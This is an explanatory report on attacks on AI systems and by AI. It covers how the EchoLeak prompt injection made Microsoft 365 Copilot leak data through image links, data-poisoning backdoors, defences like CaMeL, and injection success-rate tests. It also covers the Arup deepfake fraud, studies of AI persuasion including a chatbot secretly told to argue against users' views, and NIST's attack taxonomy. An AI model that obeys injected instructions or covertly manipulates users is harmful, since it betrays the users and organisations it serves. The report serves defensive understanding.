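The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted would enter at the perception level, through text a developer collects from the web. It exploits a weakness in how developers build models: they train on documents nobody has checked, with a method that learns rare patterns as well as common ones. The effect is at the software level, since the model produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears. If the attacker planted a false belief instead, the entry point and the weakness would be the same, but the effect would be at the perception level, in the answers that users read and may believe.

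## An email that redirects an AI assistant

Data poisoning requires the attacker's text to reach a model during training, but indirect prompt injection works on a finished AI system without changing the model's weights. The attacker puts instructions in something the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed an example, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. A stranger's email could make Copilot send out a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything.

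Specialists disagree about whether such an attack exploits a software flaw or deceives the assistant, and the two views suggest different defences. The same question arises when a robot or a car follows an order written on a sign.

### How EchoLeak worked

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it looks for relevant passages in the material the employee can open. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists emails, stored files and Teams chats among Copilot's sources. Copilot gives the question and the passages to a language model, which writes the answer. An answer about a project may draw on a colleague's report, a spreadsheet and an email from a supplier.

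*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit this. An outsider sends the employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but includes instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieves the email together with confidential material. The model follows the instructions and writes some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program automatically tries to load the image, and this request carries the data to the attacker. The employee would probably notice only a missing picture.

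Security specialists call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The attack still requires the victim to ask Copilot about something close enough to the email's subject for Copilot to retrieve the email.

Microsoft had built Copilot to screen incoming text for injected instructions, remove outside links from its answers and load images only from approved sites. Aim Security found a way around each safeguard. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, sees the same "lethal trifecta" in many products: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but each comes with a feature that customers want.

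Aim Security told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in real attacks. Microsoft probably based that statement on its own records, because a victim would have had little reason to report a missing picture.

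Earlier attacks similar to EchoLeak stole data when the victim clicked on a link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to make the click unnecessary. Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI product in use. The only known thefts using EchoLeak were the researchers' own demonstrations, and Willison had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

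After the disclosure, according to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot began stripping certain links and images from incoming content. Microsoft also reportedly let customers stop it from using outside emails in some situations. Stripping links closes one route for data to leave the company, but the model can still treat an instruction in an email as if it came from the user.

### Why a model can follow the wrong person's instructions

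This weakness was public knowledge two years before EchoLeak. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly studied users who attacked a chatbot themselves, for example by persuading it to break its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model which retrieves text from elsewhere also exposes its users to attacks by strangers. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. Hidden text on that page changed the chatbot's behaviour.

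They described how an attacker can deliver the instructions by leaving them on a web page for a search to find, emailing them or tricking users into pasting them into a chatbot. They classified the attacks by harm rather than technique, so that the classes would remain useful as techniques improved. The classes include theft of information, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated answers and loss of service. In one scenario, an assistant reads emails, has access to personal data and can send messages. An attacker could use it to steal the data, much as in EchoLeak, or make it forward the malicious email to other people's assistants, spreading the attack like a computer worm.

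The weakness comes from how a language model receives its input. Suppose an employee asks an assistant whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery. The assistant might assemble a text containing its developer's instructions, then the employee's question, then three retrieved emails, one of them from a stranger. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A secretary who opens a letter asking for the company's accounts knows that the request comes from the letter's author and not from the manager, but the model has to infer where each request comes from using the wording and position of the text.

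Developers can put labels around the stranger's email to mark it as outside material, and train the model to ignore commands inside them. Both measures help, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence, and no separate mechanism stops the model from acting on the stranger's words. The model ignores labelled commands because training has made that response likely, and an attacker may find a wording that makes it less likely.

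### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Many security specialists compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by inserting whatever a visitor types between single quotation marks in an SQL command. A customer called O'Brien will cause an error, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and reads "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by typing a quotation mark followed by a command, which the database then carries out.

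Programmers can prevent this completely with a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the command's structure. The visitor's text then goes into the slot, where the database treats it as a name whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise malicious text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because developers may then expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection. Both attacks get a system to treat data as instructions, but a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers use labels and training to try to impose a distinction that the model does not have. He concluded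 that they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

David C prefers to describe the model as a "confused deputy". In computer security, this is a program with extensive privileges that someone with fewer privileges induces to act on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. If the remaining risk is too high, he advises against using a language model for the task.

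He also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Monitoring is more promising because attackers often need several attempts, so a series of failed actions may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

By this argument, a model cannot guarantee that it will ignore a stranger's orders, though training could make failures very rare. Even rare failures matter when an attacker can easily send thousands of emails, and a parameterised query has no such failure rate. The comparison is still partly useful, because developers can separate instructions from data in ordinary software outside the model.

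### Designs that limit what outside text can trigger

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich took this approach with CaMeL, a system they proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two language models and a conventional program. One model receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a list of steps. The other reads the outside text and extracts the information the steps require, but it cannot use tools. The program carries out the steps, records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against security rules.

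Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the date of a meeting in a supplier's email and add it to the calendar. The steps are to open the email, find the date and create the calendar entry. If the email also contains an unauthorised command to forward the company's contracts, CaMeL prevents that command from adding a step. CaMeL does not protect against false information, so if the supplier gives the wrong date, the assistant will still enter it.

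A rule that kept internal data out of outside web addresses would have stopped EchoLeak at its last stage, even if the model had followed the email's instructions. But CaMeL, which enforces such rules, completed 77 per cent of the tasks on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks for assistants, compared with 84 per cent for an assistant without the defence. CaMeL is least suitable when outside text has to determine the steps, as when a user asks the assistant to do everything on a list that a colleague has emailed. Somebody also has to write the security rules, and if they are too strict, the assistant will ask for permission so often that users start approving requests without reading them.

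David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, Copilot would lose access to internal files as soon as it read a stranger's email, which would have prevented EchoLeak. But Copilot could no longer tell an employee whether a supplier's quotation fitted the department's budget, because that requires both the email and an internal file. Reddy and Gujral accept a similar drawback in their proposal to keep outside emails separate, since Copilot might then ignore relevant information.

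### How often attacks succeed

In 2026 tests, attacks on leading models succeeded between zero and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model, the task and the attacker's persistence. The largest public test was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine developers. Participants wrote text that an agent would read during a task. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, hide it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline.

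About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded against every model. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, because the participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually know less. But a success rate per attempt can understate the danger from someone who keeps trying.

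The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, depended on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, 86 per cent of attacks would have succeeded by the tenth. The slower rise suggests that some tasks were easy to attack and others resisted repeated attempts, so the risk from repeated attempts cannot be calculated from the first-attempt rate alone.

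Later models did better on fixed tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2 per cent of cases after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, and in none of 129 web browsing tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for these attacks.

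Google DeepMind's recent Gemini models fall for fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition, but research from the same company gives reason to doubt that the problem is nearly solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues report much higher success rates for an automated attacker that adapts to the model's responses. It succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios, and against three leading open-weight models in 99.

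| Model | Setting | Attempts | Successful attacks (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | Rate per attempt | 0.5 | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | Rate per attempt | 8.5 | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1 | VentureBeat |
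| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0 | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Automated attacker | Up to 150 | 13 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Automated attacker | Up to 320 | 34 | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Automated attacker | Up to 320 | 99 each | Kurakin and colleagues |

These tests differ too much to be used to rank the companies' models. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the safeguards around Gemini, and their attacker aimed for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. They were testing whether a model recognises whose instructions to follow rather than whether it recognises danger, so a model that failed might still refuse to send out confidential files.

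Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 attempts when weaker Gemini models ran the attacks, but only 87 per cent when another copy of Gemini 4 Argon did. A model that is safe when its developer releases it may therefore become less safe as attackers get better models. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

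### Robots and cars that obey a sign

A robot that uses a language model to plan its actions may read text in its surroundings as well as commands from its owner. Suppose a delivery robot passes a notice telling all delivery robots to leave their parcels by the wall, and its camera and software read the notice correctly. If the robot leaves its parcel there, its mistake is treating the notice as an order. Stickers that make a car misread a stop sign cause a different failure, because the car would have responded properly if it had read the sign correctly.

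*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar machines, classifies these two cases separately, according to the first point at which an attacker makes the system's information untrustworthy. A written command does this in the robot's surroundings, where a working camera can read it. An attack that alters pixels, light or sound does it at the sensor's input. The survey records the attacker's method, the path through the system and the final effect separately, since both attacks can end in the same dangerous movement.

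The distinction matters for defence. A better image-recognition model would help a car read a stop sign with stickers on it. It would not protect the delivery robot from a malicious notice, and might even let the robot read one from farther away.

Cars face a harder problem than email assistants because they have to follow some of the words they see. A car that ignored all written instructions would drive past a "road closed" sign. The car also has to judge who put a sign there, and road signs carry no digital signature for a camera to check. Designers could still limit what a sign can trigger, as CaMeL limits what an email can trigger. For example, an unfamiliar sign might be allowed to slow or stop a car but never to make it exceed the speed limit or enter an oncoming lane. A prankster could still strand such a car, as the man in Denver did with traffic cones.

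### Software flaw, deception or misused authority

Microsoft's records classify EchoLeak as a software flaw. Each entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has a number, which for EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711, and usually a type from a standard list. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, gives the type as "Command Injection". A later copy at GCVE, another vulnerability database, contains data that Microsoft updated in February 2026 and gives the broader type "Injection", so the label for the same flaw seems to have changed. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, an entry for a different Copilot flaw, uses "command injection" again.

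Both types refer to a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as the apostrophe in the SQL example. This describes prompt injection poorly, because the attacker can write the instructions in ordinary English, with no special characters to remove. A stronger reason than the label for classifying it as a software attack is that retrieved text can determine what the system does next. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running arbitrary code for this reason.

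Other researchers emphasise deception. *The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, describes instruction injection as an attack on an agent's perception, and argues that the confusion between instructions and data is not an implementation flaw that developers can correct. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) likewise puts prompt injection in the "perception layer", together with altered images. One argument for this view is that the attacker changes no code and succeeds through the choice of words, as a confidence trickster does. However, the agent may read the email correctly and be mistaken only about who is giving the order.

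In describing the confused deputy, David C avoids this choice by asking what the assistant has permission to do. Each of the three answers points to different defences.

| View of the attack | Where the weakness lies | Defences it favours | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Handling of incoming text and of the model's output | Patches, filters, removal of links and images | Attackers can reword the instructions or find another route |
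| Deception | The model's judgement of whose words count | Training, labels for outside text, checks on the agent's intentions | Attacks become rarer, but some still succeed |
| Misused authority | The permissions of an assistant that strangers can influence | Fewer permissions, rules that ordinary software enforces | The assistant becomes less useful |

Developers can combine these defences. Piccardo and colleagues propose auditing the text an agent reads, verifying its intentions and adding "circuit breakers" to contain the damage. They illustrate their framework with an invented case of fraud but don't test it on a working system. How people classify an attack mainly affects what they do first and when they consider the problem solved. Microsoft's patch was the right immediate response to EchoLeak because it quickly closed a known route. But a company that treats the case as a software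 fault that has been fixed may never ask whether Copilot needs to read strangers' emails and confidential files together. Limiting permissions is the most durable of the three approaches because it still works when an attacker finds wording that gets past the filters and the model's training.

EchoLeak enters at the perception level, through an email that the assistant reads. The flaw is at the software level, because the design combines a stranger's text and the user's request in one stream and gives the model access to private files. The effect is also at the software level, because data leave the company without authorisation and nobody has to believe anything false. An attack that makes a robot obey a malicious sign has the same entry level and flaw as EchoLeak, but its effect is a physical action.

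## A faked video call and other deception of people who decide

The fraud on Arup, a British engineering firm, depended entirely on a person's false belief, unlike EchoLeak. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting with people he took for colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-generated pictures or recordings made to look or sound like real people. Arup's computers worked normally throughout, and its chief information officer doubts that this was a cyberattack in the strict sense.

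### The call that removed the employee's doubt

In mid-January, the finance employee received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction, according to Kong's *Everyone looked real*. Chen and Magramo's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call* reports that he suspected phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to get money or passwords.

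The sender then invited him to a video meeting. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported four to six other participants. They looked and sounded like colleagues he knew, so he dropped his doubts. Police later concluded that all of them were fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the fraudsters had built them from public recordings, including some on YouTube.

The Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters had recorded the video meeting in advance. The employee gave a short introduction and then listened to instructions. The fraudsters posed as busy executives, which made him reluctant to interrupt. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant messaging.

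Within a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts, an average of about HK$13 million (US$1.7 million) each. The fraudsters also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible, according to The Standard. The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, and police received a report on 29 January. Arup did not identify itself as the victim until May. The investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

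The employee's first suspicion was correct, and it came from the request rather than a visual flaw. He then tested it against evidence that the fraudsters had supplied. The familiar faces seemed like independent witnesses, but they all came from one source, like meter readings that an attacker has altered to agree.

Calling the finance chief's usual number before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud, since contact with head office later exposed it. Each of the 15 transfers was another opportunity to check. Police did not mention a requirement for a second person to verify the payments independently. Asking a colleague might not have helped, because the fraudsters had also contacted other staff.

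The programs involved all worked correctly. The video software displayed what it received, and the money was transferred because an employee authorised the payments. Arup said the fraud had not compromised any of its internal systems, according to Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*.

### How well people recognise deepfakes

Looking more closely at the screen might not have helped the employee. *As good as chance*, a review that combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people told real items from fake ones with an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. People did best on audio (62.1 per cent), followed by video (57.3), images (53.2) and text (52.0).

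Because the margin of error, from 48.9 to 62.1 per cent, includes 50, the review concludes that people perform at chance level. That range is consistent with guessing but doesn't prove it. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (2026), by Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants. It found almost the same average, 56.1 per cent, but concluded that people do better than chance. The difference between these conclusions is unimportant for a company deciding whether to rely on its staff to spot deepfakes by eye. Attempts to improve detection, such as training, raised the averages only to 65.1 per cent in the first review and 62.2 per cent in the second.

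How well people detect deepfakes also depends heavily on the quality of the fake, which an average doesn't show. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people correctly judged 71 per cent of "easy" deepfake videos but only 25 per cent of "very difficult" ones. A fraudster can discard the fakes that are easy to detect before making a call.

Several newer experiments tested current technology. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used a commercial service to copy 220 people's voices from two short recordings of each. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested deepfake videos on 195 people. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had three reviewers judge each of nearly 18,000 clips and counted an answer of "uncertain" as a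 failure to recognise the clip. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used the material closest to the Arup call, clips of one person speaking made by seven recent video generators.

| Experiment | Material | Size | Fakes recognised (%) | Real items recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voices | 300 listeners | 60.8 | 67.4 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake videos | 195 viewers | 72 | 79 |
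| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Videos of crises | 53,550 judgments | 60.3 | 71.9 |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking | 2,691 clips in the collection | 52.6 | 76.0 |

A smaller test gave a similar result. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real, and the viewers correctly judged whether a clip was real 60 per cent of the time.

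People at work would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because the participants knew that they were looking for fakes. In a second experiment without that warning, Barrington and colleagues played 304 listeners pairs of clips and asked only whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a real voice and the other its clone, listeners said it was the same person about 80 per cent of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener made that mistake in only 11 per cent of pairs. But strangers' voices and faces may be easier to fake convincingly than those of close colleagues, whose habits a listener knows.

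People also can't rely much on their own doubts to alert them to a deepfake. The viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about deepfakes as about real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes.

False alarms would also be a problem for a company that relied on its employees to spot fakes. If it held 1,000 genuine video meetings for every fake one, and staff did as well as the viewers in *DF26*, they would wrongly suspect about 240 genuine meetings and still miss the fake almost half the time. Detection software doesn't yet solve the problem. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite programs that were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time on earlier deepfake videos, but Shykula and colleagues found that leading detectors did little better than chance on their newer clips.

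### Changing minds by argument

The fraudsters misled the employee about who was speaking, and he followed what he thought were his superior's orders, so they did not need to change his opinions. Persuasion works on people's opinions, and it can succeed even when they know that someone is trying to persuade them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They raised agreement by 8.3 points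 more than an unrelated chat did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached with the AI's help. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people barely noticed when more of the claims were false.

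The researchers also measured real donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

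### One open conversation against eight weeks of hints

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it, then for the eight-week experiment. For some participants, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these participants had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

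The researchers converted the results into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved 1 per cent of participants to the chatbot's side, while the single open conversation moved 21 per cent. The margin of error for the first figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open one.

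This is partly because participants seldom saw the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen an issue that touches on jobs and money and added economic news and suggested topics partway through. The message was also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Even among people who received it, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

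The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while the effects of some of the covert messages had weeks to fade. Velez and colleagues therefore looked at participants with whom there had been an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey. The covert effect was larger in this group, but still less than a third of the open one. This result is only suggestive, because participants were not randomly assigned to the group.

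The weak result for covert persuasion doesn't show that faked meetings are unlikely to work, because fraudsters and propagandists face different problems. A fraudster can choose one person who controls a bank account, arrange the conversation and supply the evidence. The deception has to last only until the money has gone. Similarly, a donor in the charity experiment could forget every argument within months and the charity would still keep the donation. A propagandist has to reach many people who are busy with other things, and the effect has to last until they vote.

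A small average effect can still be useful to a propagandist. If a chatbot had 10 million users and persuaded 1 per cent of them to change sides, that would be 100,000 people, although the experiment cannot show whether the true figure is that high. Stronger messages would be easier to notice. Participants already rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it.

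### Do the users belong to the system?

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering". In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), he argued that it was not a cyberattack "in the purest sense", because it did not affect the company's systems or data, and that people have always deceived one another for gain. But in 2024 he had listed deepfakes among the "regular attacks" on Arup, so the victim's own use of "attack" varies.

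The Hong Kong government makes a similar distinction between cyber-dependent crimes, such as illegal access to programs or data, and cyber-enabled crimes, which are traditional crimes that computers make larger or easier. The fraud against Arup was cyber-enabled. A criminal with a good disguise might have done the same thing in a meeting room, though impersonating several people the employee knew would have been much harder.

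Keeping the categories apart is useful in practice. If everyone who uses a computer is part of the computing system, an email with a false excuse for missing work counts as an attack on it. Researchers who studied cognitive hacking had the same trouble with advertising. Security staff also cannot repair a person's judgement with a software update, so a count that mixes the two categories may mislead them about what to fix.

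The opposing view is that a payment system includes the people who approve payments. A company gives an employee this role because it wants a check that a program cannot perform, and someone who defeats that check has defeated part of the system. In *Text-to-3D Model Generation Accuracy*, a University of Virginia thesis that also covers the Arup fraud, Shirazi similarly argues that attackers exploit the relationships between employees, technology and corporate authority.

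Another Hong Kong case supports this reply. Chen and Magramo report that criminals used deepfakes at least 20 times to fool facial recognition programs by imitating the people on stolen identity cards. Most specialists would agree that this was an attack on a computing system. If a clerk compared the faces on a screen instead, the criminals could use the same fake for the same purpose, and it would be odd to say that this was no longer an attack on a computing system.

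A workable boundary includes people when the system needs their decisions in order to act. The Arup employee counts because his approval released the money. Power plant operators also count, because their response to false readings controls the machinery. A voter who reads propaganda on a website does not, although propaganda may do more harm to society than a stolen payment. This boundary is narrower than the phrase "those who rely on it" in the definition of an attack, which would also cover investors misled by the Emulex hoax.

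Covert persuasion by a chatbot is an attack by that definition if an outsider secretly changes the chatbot's instructions to cause it. If the company that owns the chatbot orders the same persuasion, users would see identical answers, but the system is doing what its owner wants, so this is manipulation of users and not an attack.

### Calling back on a known number

Hong Kong police advise people to ask video callers to turn their heads, test them with questions, and confirm requests for money by telephone. The first two checks would have exposed the Arup meeting, because the fake participants were recordings and could not respond. But these checks require an employee to challenge a superior in front of others, and some fraudsters can now change their faces live. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tests whether asking callers to move exposes two live face-swapping programs, but it had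 only six volunteers, too few to show how reliable such requests would be in ordinary use.

Confirmation by telephone is more robust because it doesn't depend on spotting a fake. The employee ends the call, finds the executive's number in the company's own directory and rings it. The source of the number is essential, as a recent US case shows. Prosecutors have charged three people over a $129 million fraud (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). The accused allegedly posed as chief executives and told employees to contact outside lawyers, whom they also impersonated. An employee who rang one of these "lawyers" would have felt that a second person had confirmed the payment. One of the accused kept a script meant to stop victims from discussing the matter with colleagues.

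A callback rule that applies only to junior staff would leave executives unprotected. International Business Times UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) describes a chief executive who transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after fraudsters impersonated the company's chairman on WhatsApp. If every large payment to a new account requires a callback, regardless of who requests it, employees can check a request without accusing the boss of being an impostor. A second approver also helps if they check the request separately instead of watching the same video.

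Callbacks can still fail if a criminal has diverted the executive's telephone line, because a cloned voice might answer. They also delay urgent payments and don't protect against a dishonest executive. They are useless against slow persuasion, because there is no single request to confirm. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could instead send chatbots the same questions over time and check whether the answers become more political.

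The Arup fraud entered at the perception level, through a message and a video meeting that misled an employee. The flaw was in the procedure, which let an employee release large sums based on faces and voices that nobody had verified through another channel. The effect, the employee's false belief, was also at the perception level, and the money was lost when the banks carried out payments he had authorised.

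## NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker wants, can do and knows. NIST publishes it as voluntary guidance for people who build, test and oversee AI systems, and has revised it several times since 2019. The taxonomy works well for altered road signs and poisoned training data, but is little help with flipped memory bits, malicious software packages or deceived employees. The Arup fraud, for example, would fall outside it because the criminals used AI to deceive a person and did not attack a model.

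### Three questions from 2006

The basic divisions are older than NIST's work. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno et al., 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, which change what the system learns, from exploratory attacks, which probe or mislead it without changing its training. The security violation is either to integrity, when harmful items get past the system, or to availability, when the system makes so many errors that people stop using it. Specificity is whether the attacker cares about particular items or any item of a general kind. Each criterion has two options, so the scheme has eight classes.

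*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest final edition of NIST's taxonomy, describes an attack on spam filters in which someone sends junk mail full of words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter that learns from this junk starts to block legitimate messages. The attack is causative and indiscriminate, and it violates availability. It would be targeted if the attacker used only words likely to appear in a rival's bid for a contract, so that the filter blocked that one email. A spammer carries out an exploratory attack on integrity by adding harmless words to an advertisement to get it past a filter that has already been trained.

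This scheme suited systems that accept or reject inputs. It fits less well when the attacker wants to steal information from a model, because neither of its two types of violation covers theft.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST's first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, October 2019), arranged attacks, defences and consequences in a hierarchy and included a glossary. Four of its five authors worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. NIST never finalised this draft and replaced it with a new one in March 2023. It published the finished edition on 4 January 2024, under the title that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues have used since. When it announced that edition, NIST warned that developers had no foolproof defence against such attacks.

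The March 2025 edition reorganised the part on generative AI and added material on agents and supply chains. It also introduced an index that gives each class of attack a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev said the numbers let people refer to attacks precisely and help companies build products that check compliance. They could also make it easier to combine reports from different organisations, which Howard and Longstaff found impossible in the 1990s.

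### The five dimensions

The 2025 edition classifies an attack along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training or deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Loss of availability, integrity violation, privacy compromise or, for generative systems, misuse |
| Attacker's capabilities | Control of training data, the model, its source code, its inputs or outside material it reads; ability to send it queries |
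| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (grey-box) or little to none (black-box) |

A predictive system assigns a label or a number to its input, as a spam filter does. A generative system produces new content, such as text or pictures. The boundary depends partly on use, since a language model can also make predictions, such as whether a review is favourable.

Classifying attacks by life-cycle stage covers much of what Barreno's question about influence covered. Poisoning happens mainly during training, while evasion and prompt injection happen during deployment. With generative systems, one company often trains a model that many others adapt and build into products, so a weakness introduced at the first company can reach users who have never heard of that company.

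Misuse means bypassing the restrictions an owner has placed on a system, for instance by persuading a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. The attacker may be an ordinary user of the system. The chatbot's answer might be accurate, arrive on time and expose no secret, so the other three goals would not cover such an attack.

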